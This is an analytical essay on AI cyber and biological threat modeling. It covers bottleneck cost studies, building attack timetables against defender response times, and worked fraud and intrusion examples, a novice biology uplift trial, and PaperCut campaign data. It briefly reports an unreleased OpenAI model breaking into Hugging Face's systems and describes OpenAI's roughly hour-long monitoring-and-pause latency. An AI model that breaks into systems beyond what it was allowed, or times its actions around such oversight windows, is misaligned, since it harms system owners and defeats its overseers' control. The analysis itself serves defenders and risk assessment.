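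The researchers chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing, from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They divided each attack into seven stages, from studying the target to stealing data or causing damage. To find the costly stages, they asked ten security experts at Google about 13 major attacks since 2010. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money each stage would take a typical Google security expert without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars and called any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck.

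Building the malicious software and other tools was the most common bottleneck, taking 36% of the resources on average. Studying the target took another 19%. If AI cut the resources needed for both stages to a tenth, an average attack would take about half the resources it does now. The other stages would still take 45% of the original resources, however good the model became at these two.

The estimates are rough because only one or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack. A single case can also change the averages greatly. Including the SolarWinds attack of 2020 raises the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000.

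Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges related to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. Newer models are far more capable, so the method will stay relevant longer than the score. The researchers suggest measuring completion time as well as success, but they scored the challenges only by whether the model succeeded within 30 commands. These scores alone can't support their conclusion that AI mainly increases attackers' speed and scale.

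A threat model needs a timetable as well as a list of costs, because the most expensive stages of an attack aren't always the slowest. Ten people can finish a hundred days of programming in ten days if the work divides well. Waiting three weeks for a delivery costs an attacker almost nothing but may determine when the attack happens.

### Building the timetable

An analyst can build one in five steps:

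1. List every stage the harm requires, including those away from a computer, and note which stages have to wait for others.
2. For each stage, record the success rate, the human time, the agent time and any fixed delay that neither can shorten. If the attacker can retry a failed stage, use the expected time with restarts. If a failure ends the attempt, multiply the success rates of the stages.
3. Add up the times along each chain of stages that depend on one another. The longest chain determines the total time.
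4. Compare this total with the defender's response time, measuring both from the same event.
5. Change the uncertain figures and look for the point at which the outcome changes.

For the fourth step, some defenders publish their response times. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the monitoring OpenAI introduced for its own models after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. An analyst estimating oversight latency should add the time before detection and the time needed to carry out the pause to this total of about an hour.

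### A tenfold gain that saves two days

Suppose a fraudster wants a company to pay a false invoice. An agent does the research and writing ten times as fast as a person, but it can't speed up the bank or the company.

| Stage | Has to wait for | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the company and its suppliers | nothing | 5 days | 0.5 days |
| Write the false invoice | the research | 3 days | 0.3 days |
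| Open a bank account | nothing | 6 days | 6 days |
| Wait for payment | the invoice and the account | 30 days | 30 days |

When a person carries out the fraud, the longest chain of stages is research, writing and payment, which takes 38 days. With the agent, research and writing take less than a day, so the bank account becomes the slowest preparation and the fraud takes 36 days in total. Making two of the four stages ten times faster shortens the whole fraud by 5%.

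The company's staff phone suppliers to confirm new bank details. Suppose this check takes up to ten days and catches nine in ten false invoices. The call comes at least 20 days before the payment is due, whether a person or an agent wrote the invoice, so a false invoice has a 10% chance of success either way.

The result barely depends on how fast the agent is. The agent could take seven times as long on research and writing as the table shows and still finish before the bank account opened. If the company paid invoices on the day they arrived, before anyone had phoned, the outcome would change, including for the slow fraudster. An analyst should therefore put more effort into checking the company's payment rules than into timing the agent.

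### A small gain that changes the outcome

In a second example, an intruder sets off an alarm on entering a company's network and has to copy some files before security staff disconnect the system. Without an agent, the intruder needs 70 minutes: 40 to find the files, 20 to gain access to them and 10 to copy them. Staff respond after 60 minutes on average, so the intruder is usually too late. An agent's help cuts the search to 28 minutes and leaves the other stages unchanged. The total falls by only 17%, to 58 minutes, but this is slightly less than the average response time.

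Success rates and uncertainty make the change less abrupt. Suppose the search succeeds 90% of the time, gaining access 80% of the time, copying always works, and any failure ends the attempt. The intruder then gets the files in 72% of attempts if nobody interferes. Suppose also that the response is equally likely to come at any moment between 45 and 75 minutes after the alarm.

| Intruder's total time | Chance of finishing before the response | Chance of getting the files |
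|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| 70 minutes | 17% | 12% |
| 58 minutes | 57% | 41% |
| 45 minutes | 100% | 72% |
| 20 minutes | 100% | 72% |

Saving 12 minutes more than triples the intruder's chance of success. Going from 45 minutes to 20 adds nothing, even though it would look much more impressive in a benchmark. Below 45 minutes, only a higher success rate would help the intruder, and the defender would gain only by responding faster or slowing the intruder down.

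Small measurement errors matter much more here than in the invoice example. If the 58-minute figure could be off by ten minutes either way, the intruder's chance of success could be anywhere from 17% to 65%, and the threat model should report that range. Success rates need to be measured just as carefully. If the agent found the files faster but succeeded in only 30% of searches instead of 90%, the chance of getting them within 58 minutes would be about 14%, barely above the 12% for an intruder without the agent.

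### When physical work decides the outcome

A quick answer can't shorten some stages of laboratory work, because cells take days to grow and beginners have to learn to handle them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to work on five tasks that model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half were randomly given access to leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, while the others could use only the internet.

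Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This difference is not statistically significant.

AI did speed up some of the work. The group with AI finished the cell-culture task about six days sooner and submitted their first requests for materials earlier. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. But they asked for the correct materials only about as often as the other group, because the models frequently suggested the wrong ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show manual techniques that are hard to describe in text.

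The trial was too small to rule out a large effect on the core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. Some people who had made good progress might have finished if they had had more than eight weeks, so some of the failures are censored attempts.

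The trial also does not show what people could do with the models of late 2026, which may make fewer mistakes about materials. On the other hand, the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials. Anyone trying to cause harm would have to obtain both, and a threat model would need to include the delays and chances of failure in doing so.

### Sooner, more often or newly possible

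"AI makes attacks faster" can mean that the same harm happens sooner, that it happens more often, or that an attacker can now do something that was impossible at human speed. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

To show that a harm would happen sooner, an analyst needs to know how long the whole chain of steps takes both people and agents, including fixed delays and failed attempts. A speed ratio for one stage isn't enough, as the false invoice example shows. The analyst also has to show that the time saved matters. A company that suffers a break-in on Monday instead of Wednesday is worse off mainly if it would have patched the flaw on Tuesday, or if the attacker does more damage in the two extra days.

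A claim that harm would happen more often depends on throughput. The fraudster with an agent can research and write ten times as many invoices in the same working time. If one in ten gets past the check, sending a hundred invoices instead of ten produces ten payments instead of one, although each fraud still takes more than a month. The evidence should therefore include the number of completed harms per month and the human work and money they required. It should also show whether the attacker could run out of targets or bank accounts.

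Counting only the first stage can greatly exaggerate the harm. GreyNoise's figures for the PaperCut campaign fell from one level of access to the next.

| What the attacker achieved | Number | Share of all breached systems |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into a PaperCut system | 440 | 100% |
| Collected login details | 280 | 64% |
| Extracted deeper system or network secrets | 147 | 33% |
| Gained full control of the network | 12 | 3% |

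An analyst who counted every break-in as a full takeover would overestimate takeovers by a factor of 37. But 12 takeovers may be too low a figure for a forecast, because the attacker was slow to follow up. To attribute the increase to AI, the analyst would also need to estimate how many systems the same attacker would have breached without agents.

The claim that something was impossible at human speed is the hardest to support, because people use automated tools too. Nobody could break into 11 organisations in 26 seconds by typing commands, but an ordinary program can run a finished exploit against many systems at once. The WannaCry ransomware spread automatically between computers in 2017, years before AI agents existed. An AI agent's speed should be compared with that of a well-staffed team using the best non-AI tools.

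Even a large team of skilled people can be too slow if the stages of an attack depend on one another. Suppose an attack requires five decisions in a row, each based on the result of the last, and a person needs two minutes for each. If the defender responds within five minutes, extra people don't help, because they can't make the second decision before they know the result of the first. An agent that decides in ten seconds could finish all five in under a minute. To support the claim that an agent's speed makes such an attack feasible, researchers would have to time skilled people and agents on the same chain of decisions, against a defender with a realistic response time, and show that the agent repeatedly succeeds where the people run out of time.

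In one of the PaperCut attacker's fastest takeovers, GreyNoise recorded seven minutes from the break-in to full control of an American high school's network. Most organisations would need longer than that to investigate an alert. A skilled person with prepared scripts might have been as fast as the attacker.
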